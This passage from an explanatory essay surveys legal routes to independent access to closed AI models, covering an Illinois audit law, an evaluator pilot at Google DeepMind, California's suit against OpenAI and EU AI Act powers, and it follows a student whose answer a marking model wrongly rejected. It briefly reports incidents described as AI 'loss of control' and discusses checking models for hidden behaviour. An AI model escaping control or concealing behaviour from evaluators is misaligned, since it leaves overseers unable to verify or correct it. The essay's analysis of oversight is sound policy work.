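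Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. Its main requirement, as described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), is that from 1 January 2028 frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish a summary of each. Developers will still hire their own auditors, and the summaries might leave out the evidence.

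A compliance audit checks whether a company does what the law requires, which an auditor can often settle with documents, logs and interviews. If the vendor of the exam board's marking model were large enough for the law to apply, an auditor might confirm that the vendor had tested the model as required without ever learning why it rejected "carne". The model's activations would become relevant if the auditor had to decide whether a safety claim about the model was true.

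MINT Research presents a pilot at Google DeepMind as one way to give auditors secure access before such duties begin. Three of the company's staff write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Keeping the prompts secret stops a company from preparing its model for the exact questions. But the evaluator may still see only the model's answers, so this guarantee does not give interpretability researchers the access they need to the model's internals.

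Goyal and colleagues cite proposed legislation in Congress that would require audits of frontier AI companies, but it gives nobody access unless it passes. Courts can also provide access, though more slowly, by ordering a company to hand over evidence that it would never volunteer. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Any evidence OpenAI had to hand over would go first to the state's lawyers, though, and courts often keep trade secrets sealed.

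### European powers over developers

The European Commission can gain access to a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, without the developer's permission. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows it to demand documents and other information from the developer. If these aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

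To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article doesn't name weights or activations, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them, especially as the Commission could argue that it needs evidence from inside the model to answer a question about hidden behaviour. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

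This reverses most of the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI set for their own evaluators. The Commission decides whom to send and what to ask, and the company can't end the evaluation over results it dislikes. But the public might learn less, because the Act protects trade secrets that officials and their experts come across and doesn't oblige the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. An expert working for the Commission might have to keep findings confidential, whereas METR can say publicly that Anthropic made an unjustified redaction.

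The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluations that companies arrange themselves. Signing it is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code asks for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term. A company could therefore offer chat access for one evaluation and access to activations for another, and defend both as appropriate. Companies report the results mainly to the Commission's AI Office, and the public can expect summaries at most.

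None of these rules gives an ordinary researcher the right to train a probe on a closed model. She would have to join an organisation that a company invites, work for an auditor that a company hires, or persuade the Commission to appoint her.

### The candidate's right to an explanation

The candidate who lost her mark might herself have a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when someone bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

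The Act lists systems that assess what students have learned as high-risk. One mark on a vocabulary test probably isn't significant enough to count, but a failed exam that lost her a university place might be. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this right from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, so it is less clear how soon she could rely on the right.

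Her claim would be against the exam board, because the duty falls on whoever uses the system, not on the company that built it. The board could explain that a language model marked her translation wrong and that no person reviewed the mark. That might satisfy Article 86 without anyone examining the model's internals, and only she would receive the explanation. If she asked why the model marked it wrong when "carne" does mean "meat", the board would have to ask the vendor, and the vendor might not know.
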